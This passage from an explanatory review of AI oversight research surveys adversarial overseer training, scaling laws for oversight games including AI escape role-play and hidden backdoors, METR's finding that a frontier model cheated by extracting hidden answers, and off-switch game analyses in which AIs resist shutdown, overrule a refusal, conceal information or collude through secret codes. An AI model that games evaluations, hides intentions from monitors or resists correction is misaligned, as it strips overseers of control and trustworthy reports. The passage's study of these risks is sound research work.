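Changing the rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% on the validation tasks compared with the default table, and by 32% on LiveCodeBench compared with the fixed rewards of 0 or 1. These are large differences, but each comes from a single training run.

Part of the improvement comes from abstaining. The fixed rewards of 0 or 1 gave nothing for abstaining, while the controller's tables gave between 0.1 and 0.55. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining did so 97.5% of the time, which cut its hallucination rate to 1% but made it useless. The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer validation tasks it would have abstained on, it failed 86% of the time, compared with 58% on all tasks. On LiveCodeBench it abstained too much for the developer's purposes. It solved fewer problems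 than the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and it did worse than the untrained model on the developer's scale.

Oversight collapsed in the run with the default table, where the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time a little over halfway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the game's incentives, since auditing stopped being worthwhile as correct programs became more common. That may be only part of the reason, because more than half of the solver's responses on validation tasks were still wrong at the end. Under the default table, the auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for abstaining on a faulty program. If it found bugs hard to expose, it could have learned that abstaining was safer, as in the game with a weak reviewer.

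It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value were almost the same. The default table, which failed when used throughout, ranked third. Regular switching may therefore have helped more than finding the best table. A controller that switched at random would test this, but the main baselines don't include one. How often the controller switched did seem to matter. With about the same total training, 40 long rounds worked better than 80, and 160 short rounds worked worst, probably because the models had too little time to adapt to each table.

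To check whether the gains depended on particular partners, Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from eight points in the run with changing rewards. Later solvers generally did better against the full range of auditors, which is evidence against the solver circling. The auditors improved until about a quarter of the way through and then fluctuated. In another run, a 3-billion-parameter auditor also produced a positive score with the 7-billion-parameter solver, so the two models did not need to be the same size.

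### What a shared reward does not cure

A shared reward removes the rotating part of the game, but the players may still settle at the wrong point, as the Oversight Game showed. Balduzzi and colleagues say only that players in a potential game reach either a local optimum of the common function or a saddle, a point that is flat but not a peak.

The earlier game of rules and examples, with its equilibria worth 2 and 1 to each player, shows how this happens. Let p and q be the probabilities that the overseer and the model use the rule. Each player's expected reward is

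2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 3pq − p − q + 1.

The reward changes with p at a rate of 3q − 1 and with q at a rate of 3p − 1. If both players start at 0.4, both rates are positive, so p and q increase and the reward rises from 0.68 to 2. If both start at 0.3, both rates are negative, so p and q decrease and the reward rises from 0.67 to only 1. The reward rises throughout in both cases, from almost the same starting value.

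Players stuck at a saddle need a much smaller push to escape than the players who settled on examples. When both players in the xy game are rewarded for a high product and start from x = 1 and y = −1, they move towards zero together. Their reward rises from −1 to 0 and levels off, although a reward of 1 is available within the limits. A slight difference in magnitude between x and y is enough to send them on towards that higher reward.

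## How large a capability gap competition has survived in experiments

An overseer and a model learn from competing only while each side wins some of the time. How far ahead the model can get before the overseer stops winning depends on the task, so researchers have to measure it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had language models of different abilities play against each other, one as the overseer and the other trying to get past it. The models did not learn from these games. Other researchers have trained an evaluator and a model together, but the two were usually about equally capable.

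### Separate ratings for overseer and adversary

Each model played both roles and received an Elo rating for each. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

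Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in any one game to stay flat until the model could play at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increased, then level off once it played perfectly. Ratings roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

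The slope of the rising part is the number of points in the game that a player gains for each point of general ability, and it can differ between the roles. If a point of general ability adds 1 point as overseer but 2 as adversary, the adversary gains on the overseer as both players improve, even if they stay equal in general ability.

### Results in four games

The main experiments used four games:

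- **Mafia:** players try to work out through discussion which of them has a hidden hostile role.
- **Debate:** a judge reads three rounds of argument between two debaters and picks an answer.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a flaw in a program and another reviews the program.
- **Wargames:** in a role-play, one model tries to escape from a fictional AI company and another tries to prevent it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome.

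The last column of the next table gives estimates of how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimates assume that intermediate overseers are used wherever they help.

| Game | Effect of a more able overseer | Effect of a more able adversary | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Does better | About the same | 51.7% |
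| Mafia | Does better | Does better, but by less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Does slightly better | Does much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Does better | About the same | 9.4% |

In debate, more able judges did better on three of four question sets, which is the pattern a designer would want. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did hardly any better. Each set contributed only 20 questions. The pattern is partly due to debate's rules, which have one debater argue for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so skill at arguing helps both sides.

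Ability helps the adversary much more than the overseer in Backdoor Code, which looks like the most worrying result, because more of the altered programs written by more able adversaries worked. Among the programs that worked, those by more able models were no more likely to get past the reviewer, so the adversary's large gain from ability is little evidence of skill at concealment.

In Wargames, the models all used similar strategies, which may be why more capable adversaries did not win more often. Engels and colleagues also caution that playing an escaping AI system is very different from escaping.

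### What a 400-point gap means

A gap of 400 points in general ability means that Chatbot Arena's voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The largest gap in the experiments was 274 points, between the weakest model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (rated 1103), and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o (rated 1377). At that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model about 83% of the time. The success rates at 400 points are therefore linear extrapolations beyond the data.

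These percentages also can't be compared directly with one another. A judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

The low rate for Wargames probably has little to do with the capability gap. If more able adversaries do no better, a wider gap does not hurt an overseer of fixed ability, and the low rate suggests that the game is hard for a weak overseer against any opponent.

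In Backdoor Code, even the strongest adversaries won hardly more than half their contests against the weakest overseers. The drop to 10% therefore depends on the adversary's line continuing to climb steeply. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because once nearly all of a model's altered programs work, getting better at programming can't raise its success much. Engels and colleagues include such a plateau in their general model, but when they extrapolate, they assume that no game has reached one.

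Other simplifications make the estimates too favourable to the overseer. The hidden flaws only had to pass automated tests, and would often have been obvious to a person. The researchers also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, partly because many of the models were proprietary. A model trained against a particular reviewer might find weaknesses that these models did not. Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, so the results don't directly measure the much stronger models that followed.

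### Nested oversight

An overseer who cannot supervise a much stronger model might supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and it succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step.

Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both roles. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's advantage in the game over an adversary of the same general ability. At each step, the overseer faces a model Δ/n points more able, so the chance of winning every step is

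(1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))^(−n).

| Total gap | Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 400 | 9.1% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

In the first row, smaller steps make each contest easier, but the extra chances of failure outweigh this. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the overseer has no advantage, so nesting can only extend an advantage the overseer already has. The more the game favours the overseer, the more steps are worth taking, up to a limit of Δ × ln(10)/400, which is about 2 steps for a gap of 400 points and about 9 for a gap of 1,500.

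The best number of steps depends on whether greater ability helps the overseer or the adversary more. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, it helps the overseer more, so the best number of steps rises with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best only for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, a single step is best again because the intermediate overseers would themselves be at a disadvantage.

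Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. In the last row of the table, an overseer taking four steps has a 76% chance of winning each one. If a shared weakness made all four steps succeed or fail together, the chance of winning all four would be 76%. If no two steps ever failed together, it would be about 4%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could build up or shrink from one step to the next.

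The calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has beaten it, which is harder to justify. In the experiments, the overseer won by identifying the hidden player or finding the flaw in a program. Nobody then trained the losing model to be honest or checked whether it would supervise the next model faithfully.

The risk of failure also accumulates if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round fails with probability p and any failure is permanent, the chance of having kept control falls to one half after ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p) rounds. That is 69 rounds at a failure rate of 1%, and about one round at Debate's estimated failure rate of 48.3%.

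### An evaluator that learns during training

Unlike the players in these four games, the verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained faced provers with far more computing power, but those verifiers learned from known correct answers.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of reward for small language models learning mathematics. The first was a program that used fixed rules to compare the final answer with a reference answer. The second was a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that also saw the reference answer and was not updated during training. The third was the same reward model, updated throughout training. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of problems.

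| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These are the means of the scores listed for each set. For Qwen2.5 with the fixed reward model, the paper gives an average of 38.9%, which does not match the scores it lists.

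Training with the fixed reward model left both models much worse than they started. With Qwen2.5, accuracy on one test set began to collapse after about 120 steps, while the reward rose almost to its maximum of 1. The updated reward model gave rewards of around 0.5 throughout.

Each update to the reward model has three parts:

1. The rule-based program picks out a correct solution from among those the model in training has just written.
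2. An assistant model rewrites it so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the program checks that the answer is wrong.
3. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered version.

The program suits this purpose because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a separate test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, although it missed 204 other correct solutions because it couldn't match their answers. Relying on these checks seems to have kept the reward model steady, since its accuracy stayed close to 89.7% during training.

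The collapse is strong evidence that a fixed evaluator is unsafe, since it happened even though the evaluator was at least as large as the model in training and had the reference answer. People who judge by the same standards throughout training are similar to a fixed evaluator, which fits the evidence cited by Agarwal and colleagues that RLHF can make people more likely to approve wrong answers.

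*Cooper* is much weaker evidence for competition. The reward model is not rewarded when the other model loses, and it is trained only on pairs that the rule-based program has checked. The wrong solutions in those pairs are altered versions of correct ones, so they don't necessarily contain the tricks that fooled the fixed reward model. Hong and colleagues say the updates prevent such tricks, but it is not clear how. The gain over the rule-based program was only about half a percentage point, and the method cannot work without it.

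### A critic that competes with the model

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, set up something closer to a real contest. A model answers a question that an expert has also answered. A critic then sees both answers and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. The next table uses the tie rewards that did best in tests on mathematics.

| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Model earns |
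|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Without ties, the payoffs would always add to 1, so the players' interests would be completely opposed. A tie gives them a combined payoff of 1.15, and the critic does better to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure. Ties matter once the model writes about as well as the expert, because a critic forced to choose could then only guess, which would reward the model at random.

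Cai and colleagues expect a critic to need at least as much ability as the model, because telling the model's answer from the expert's on hard questions takes reasoning, so they have the critic reason before it gives a verdict. Their experiments do not test a capability gap, because one network plays both roles, which saves memory and helps it generalise. If anything, the critic has an advantage, since it can compare the two answers.

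| Training | Number puzzles (1.5 billion parameters) | Mathematics (7 billion) | Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Competition with a critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On the number puzzles, where answers are easy to check, the critic was almost as useful as an automatic checker. In mathematics, it beat the best alternative without a checker by about 8 points but was almost 9 points behind the checker. GPT-5 judged the poems, so those results depend on another model's judgments.

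Training remained stable, with the model's reward and answer length still rising, but this required several precautions. The researchers removed them one at a time from a mathematics run that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and had reached 41.3%.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critic no longer sees answers from earlier in training | 35.4% |
| Critic gives verdicts without reasoning first | 35.9% |
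| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Separate networks for critic and model | 39.4% |

Fine-tuning on the expert answers alone gave 35.7%, so the critic was no help without its record of past answers. This result supports Christiano's advice to train an evaluator against old strategies as well as new ones. The last two differences are not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from draws in debate training, so it remains unclear whether ties help.

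The method depends on experts, which would become a problem if the model surpassed them. The critic earns its reward for recognising the expert's answer, even if the model's is better. A model with a visibly better answer would then lose, and training would push it back towards the expert's level.

### Paying a model to fool its overseer

If a model doesn't deceive its overseer during training, it may simply not have found the overseer's weaknesses. One way to test this is to reward the model for deceiving the overseer. Researchers tried this in a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a flawed overseer supervises a model on a task that a better evaluator can score accurately.

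The task came from the word game Codenames. A language model with 7 billion parameters gave a one-word clue, and a fixed program used the clue to guess words from a list. The true score was the number of good words the program guessed before it guessed a bad one. The overseers were also programs with deliberate flaws. One ignored two of the four bad words, and another underestimated how closely two of the bad words matched the clue.

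In some runs, the model earned a bonus that grew with how much the overseer overrated its clue. In some, it also had to name the words its clue was meant to suggest, and a critic trained alongside it pointed to bad words that the program might guess first. The overseer then only had to decide whether any of the critic's objections was right.

| Overseer | True score without bonus | True score with bonus |
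|---|---|---|
| Ignores two bad words, no critic | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Ignores two bad words, with critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Underrates two bad words, no critic | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Underrates two bad words, with critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Without a critic, the bonus cut the true score sharply while both overseers kept giving high scores. With a critic, the overseer that ignored words did as well as one with no flaw. This was bound to happen because the critic supplied exactly the words the overseer would have skipped. The critic could not fully make up for the second flaw because that overseer misjudged the words even when the critic pointed them out. With the bonus, its verdicts were right only 65% of the time, compared with 91% for the overseer that ignored words.

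Part of the protection came from making the model name its target words. When the model named them but faced no critic, the bonus reduced the true score from 2.70 to 2.35 with the overseer that ignored words, a drop about a third as large as the earlier one.

These results suggest that a single rating poorly predicts whether oversight will work. A critic can help much more when the overseer lacks the time to look everywhere than when the overseer misjudges what the critic shows it. In the billing example, a critic that finds the dropped invoice does little to help an overseer who can't tell that dropping it was a mistake.

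### Keeping the evaluator ahead

In a proposed "oversight league", the evaluator and the model would improve together, with extra training to keep the evaluator slightly ahead. The proposal assumes that a sufficiently capable model can fool any fixed evaluator, and that people cannot improve quickly enough to keep up. It also assumes that even a brief lead for the model could be disastrous, because the model might make that lead permanent.

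Both players would train against each other's latest and past versions, much as the critic in *Escaping the Verifier* sees old answers. Only the evaluator would also receive three further kinds of training:

- practice against versions of the model simulated a few updates ahead in a closed environment;
- examples with small alterations chosen to cause it the largest errors;
- invented examples designed to earn its highest scores, which it would then learn to reject.

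Nobody has reported a test of the full scheme. GANs offer some support, since their two networks can improve together even when they are unevenly matched, but the training easily breaks down if one network gets too far ahead.

The evaluator's extra training also needs reliable labels. An example designed to earn the highest score might really be good, and an evaluator that learned to reject it would get worse. In *Cooper*, a rule-based program supplied the labels. The league would need another source for work that neither people nor programs can check. A lead is also ambiguous if the evaluator is better than the model at some parts of a task and worse at others, as the overseers in the Codenames experiment were.

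### Frontier models and their monitors

Evaluators have trouble even measuring the gap for the most capable models. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

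| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as the highest figure, and discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

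METR was testing capability and did not train an overseer to compete with the model, so the test can't show how large a gap such an overseer could survive. The measurement depended heavily on catching the cheating, since an evaluator that missed all of it would have put the time horizon more than 20 times too high. Training that rewarded the attempts this evaluator passed would have reinforced the cheating.

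METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. It attributed this partly to OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, which gives the model less reason to hide its intentions there. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

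OpenAI included this practice in guidelines it published in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, and having graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The model is therefore penalised for cheating that shows in its actions, but gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent to the grader. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

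The guidelines are a precaution, and nobody has established how much a model can be trained against its chain of thought before it starts to hide its intentions. OpenAI has some evidence from earlier training runs in which it accidentally showed graders the reasoning. After investigating, it was less concerned about those incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

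## When a shared reward fails

The overseer doesn't have to win the off-switch game as it would a contest, because accepting correction increases the AI's own expected reward, however capable the AI is. But the human in that game never errs and knows whether the AI's proposed action is good, and the AI and the human have the same reward. Critics of assistance games have questioned all of these assumptions, and defenders have answered some of the criticisms.

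### Human error and confident AIs

In the earlier example, an action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.8, and deferring to a human who never errs is worth 1.2. Suppose instead that the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, either blocking a good action or approving a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.4 × e × 1 = 1.2 − 1.6e,

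which falls below 0.8 once e exceeds 25%. Few overseers are that unreliable on easy questions, but the threshold drops quickly as the AI becomes more confident.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Error rate above which the AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 1.20 − 1.60e | 25% |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.60 − 1.80e | 11% |
| 95% | 1.85 | 1.90 − 1.95e | 2.6% |
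| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 − 1.99e | 0.5% |

A stronger model will often have good reason to be confident, and its overseer will make more mistakes as the work gets harder. Both weaken the model's incentive to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics. A designer could in principle use this result to predict when a robot will stop deferring, but would first have to know how often people make mistakes.

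In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows how an AI can listen to a person and still overrule them. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, but less than 40 if it is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answer might be wrong because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself about what she wants.

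With an error rate of 2%, there is still a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel after she says no. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose 5 if she didn't, so the AI expects booking to be worth about 2.8 even after she refuses. The AI is willing to hear her answer, but it will book the room whatever she says. Neth concludes that an AI can have an incentive to learn from people without an incentive to defer to them.

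One reply is that the AI is right to book, because if its confidence is justified, Alice does better on average when it ignores a refusal that is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this for an AI with a reasonable prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. But assistance games were supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. An AI with a strange prior might be equally confident about a plan that stops climate change and permanently turns the sky orange. Designers could try to make the AI ignore the possibility of human error, but then it would model people poorly and do worse at tasks that depend on understanding them.

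Neth also argues that an AI may not value learning. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and exact updating is too hard to compute in general. This argument is more speculative than the one from human error, which assumes only that people sometimes make mistakes. As Neth acknowledges, nothing in today's language models obviously corresponds to either kind of decision rule.

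Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax two more assumptions. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the original game, the AI makes only one decision, so it loses no future opportunities by shutting down. Suppose it instead has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. If it proposes the −1 action and the human tells it to switch off, it learns that the action is bad, but it can do better by staying on and proposing the other action in a later round. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by also letting the human answer "wait". The AI can then infer from an order to switch off that it has nothing better to offer.

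They also suggest reducing human error by asking people about short, simple steps instead of long plans. This means more questions, and each takes up someone's time. In the example above, an AI that is 95% sure gains at most 0.05 by asking, so it will act without asking if the question lowers the reward by more than that. Freedman and Gleave think people may want this, since a household robot that asked permission to pick up every mug would be useless. They describe an AI that asks only when it is really uncertain as near-corrigible. That standard seems reasonable for picking up mugs, but it relies on the AI being uncertain whenever it might be wrong.

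### Fully updated deference

An AI may also stop deferring because it expects to learn what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents his argument and his exchange about it with Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley developed assistance games.

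In the post's example, an AI gives equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer reaches for the off switch, it concludes that blue paperclips are wrong. Suppose making the right item is worth 1 to the AI and making the wrong one is worth 0, and that it expects people to achieve 0.7 if they switch it off and carry on without it.

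| AI's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make red paperclips only, or yellow staples only | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Accept shutdown | 0.7 |
| Resist shutdown, find out which item is right and make it | 1, minus the cost of finding out |

If the AI could learn nothing more, it would accept shutdown. But it can study people first, and it does better by resisting shutdown unless studying them reduces its reward by more than 0.3. An AI that foresees this has a reason to protect itself from the start, while it is still uncertain.

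Resisting would do little harm if people wanted one of the three items. But if they want something the AI has not considered, it will learn which of its three theories best fits their behaviour and fill the world with that item. The programmer's objection cannot prevent this, because the AI can only use it to choose among those three theories.

Russell replied that such an AI must have started with a prior that ruled out the truth. A well-designed AI would begin with a weak prior, converge gradually and act cautiously in the meantime. If its prior excluded people's exact preferences but allowed for something very close, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI would ask permission for that too unless it were certain that observing was harmless.

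Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of its remaining theories. He expects that any learning rule anyone can now write down would produce an average far from what people value. According to the post, the two men differ mainly on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

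A result by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how the evidence could run out. Suppose an AI gives probability b to the person's true goal and 1 − b to a rival goal. In some situation, k actions are equally good for the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are equally good for the rival. If the AI assumes that a perfectly rational person picks among the best actions at random, then seeing one of the k actions changes its probability for the true goal to

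(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m).

This is always below 1. In the Tetris example, with b = 0.2, k = 1 and m = 2, it is 1/3. If both goals favour the same actions, k equals m and the probability stays at b however long the AI watches. For instance, while air is plentiful, people who care about breathable air behave much like people who don't, so an AI that only watched them might learn little about how much they would mind losing it.

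People's behaviour is also inconsistent, so someone has to decide how an AI should infer preferences from it. Russell compared writing a rule for this to writing a program for square roots, which is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that it makes an AI easier to switch off.

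Yudkowsky's argument seems right on this narrower point. People mainly need to overrule the AI when its learning rule leads to the wrong goal, and in that case they cannot count on being able to. Uncertainty can still make an AI defer while it has a lot left to learn, and many useful assistants may be in that position. It protects least against an AI that can learn quickly and expects to outperform people afterwards.

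### Mistakes in the reward itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error makes an AI ignore an order to shut down. An action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the AI's copy of the reward has a sign error, so the AI believes the action is worth 2 + 52θ. An AI with this error expects at least 2 from the action and takes it whatever the human orders, including shutdown.

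In the 5% of cases where θ is 1, the human loses 50 from the action. Even if every other case gave the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so the human would do better not to use the AI. The original theorem does not apply, because it requires the AI to interpret the human's orders using a correct reward function and prior.

Carey then adds an override switch that always shuts the AI down when pressed. The human can order the safe alternative and press the switch if the AI disobeys. A working AI then earns 1 and a faulty one does no harm, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI that can avoid the switch will do so, and the average becomes negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes a working AI shut down as well. A reward exactly equal to what the AI would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails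 if avoiding it leaves the AI slightly better off, for example because the AI can use the switch's parts for something else.

A co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies in a comment that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that, to the co-author's knowledge, the developers of assistance games never claimed to have solved Carey's case. Both points are fair, but an off switch is most useful when another part of the system has failed. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The AI must also have no incentive to disable the module, and Carey's examples show that this is hard to achieve through rewards.

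### Private information

An AI with the right reward may still bypass the human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that has obtained code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both players the following payoff.

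| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human approves. The average across both versions is 1.

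The players do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking, for an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any question is about modern code and approves running it only on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. This raises the overall average to 1.75, the highest possible. The AI bypasses the human half the time, even though the human never makes a mistake and the two have identical interests.

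More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one player's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make every decision without any loss. The AI can therefore always defer when the human is better informed, and never needs to when it is better informed itself. A model much stronger than its overseer could come close to the second case, at least on factual questions, even though that is when people would most want it to defer.

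Communication can solve the problem. If the AI could report the type of code, the human would approve the two good combinations and refuse the others, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can convey everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But partial remedies can make the AI ask less often. In some games, giving the AI one more message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. In a variant of the file example, telling the human the exact version of the operating system raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI asks about only one type of code instead of both.

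These unrequested actions benefit the human, because the payoff really is shared. But they also remove a safeguard, because someone who sees an AI bypass its off switch cannot tell whether it is coordinating well or has a faulty reward like the one in Carey's example.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes rewarding deference for its own sake. The AI's utility has separate parts for deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task, with weights set far enough apart to rank them strictly by importance. Nayebi claims to prove that this makes an AI corrigible in the partially observable game. Such an AI loses some task reward whenever it would do better not to ask. In the file example, always asking without reporting the type of code lowers the average from 1.75 to 1. That loss may be reasonable in exchange for a reliable off switch,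 but the AI's reward is no longer just the human's.

### Helpful concealment

An AI can have a reason to hide information from a human even when they share the same goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to install one of several versions of a program. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. If one of four versions is compatible, a human who sees the full list has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing it, but is certain to choose it if the AI removes the other three.

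The AI would not need to hide things if it could tell the human which version to choose. Emmons and colleagues prove that a free and unlimited channel from the AI to the human always removes this reason for hiding things. In practice, messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

They identify two further reasons why an AI might mislead a person whose goal it shares, or withhold information from them. It might show someone a false choice to learn their preferences, if the real choice would reveal nothing useful. It might also simplify information for a person who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so the reader expects that setting to be worth 4. In a standard model of human error, people choose less reliably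 when the options are closer in value. With the model's sensitivity set to 1, they get an average of about 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, so an AI with the same goal would withhold the manual.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the AI removes only incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. But overseers of a language model don't know its policy in this sense, so a helpful omission could look the same to them as the missing invoice in the billing example.

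### Collusion between partners

When two AI systems share a reward, they can earn it in a way that defeats its purpose. This can happen in cooperative rationalisation, a method for making a classifier's decisions easier to understand. One network, the selector, picks some of the words in a text, and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Both earn reward if the prediction is right, and developers hope that the selected words will show people the reason for it.

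Suppose the texts are film reviews. The selector could pick out a comma from each favourable review and a full stop from each unfavourable one. A predictor that had learned this code would classify every review correctly, but a person looking for an explanation would see only a punctuation mark. Neither network could increase its reward by changing its behaviour, so the code is an equilibrium.

Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, point to two weaknesses in the cooperative scheme. The selector typically has no direct access to the outcome it is supposed to justify, and nothing controls what information it leaves out. They have the selector predict the outcome before choosing words. This change alone might make a secret code easier to use, since the selector would know which signal to send. They therefore add an adversary to make sure the selector leaves out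 no useful information.

In the film example, the adversary could classify the reviews from left-out words like "brilliant" and "dull", so the selector would have to include them. Yu and colleagues report that their method keeps predictions accurate and produces comprehensive explanations. The adversary can show that the selector has left something out, but it can't show that the predictor relies on the same words a person would, because the selector could include every useful word and still add its comma.

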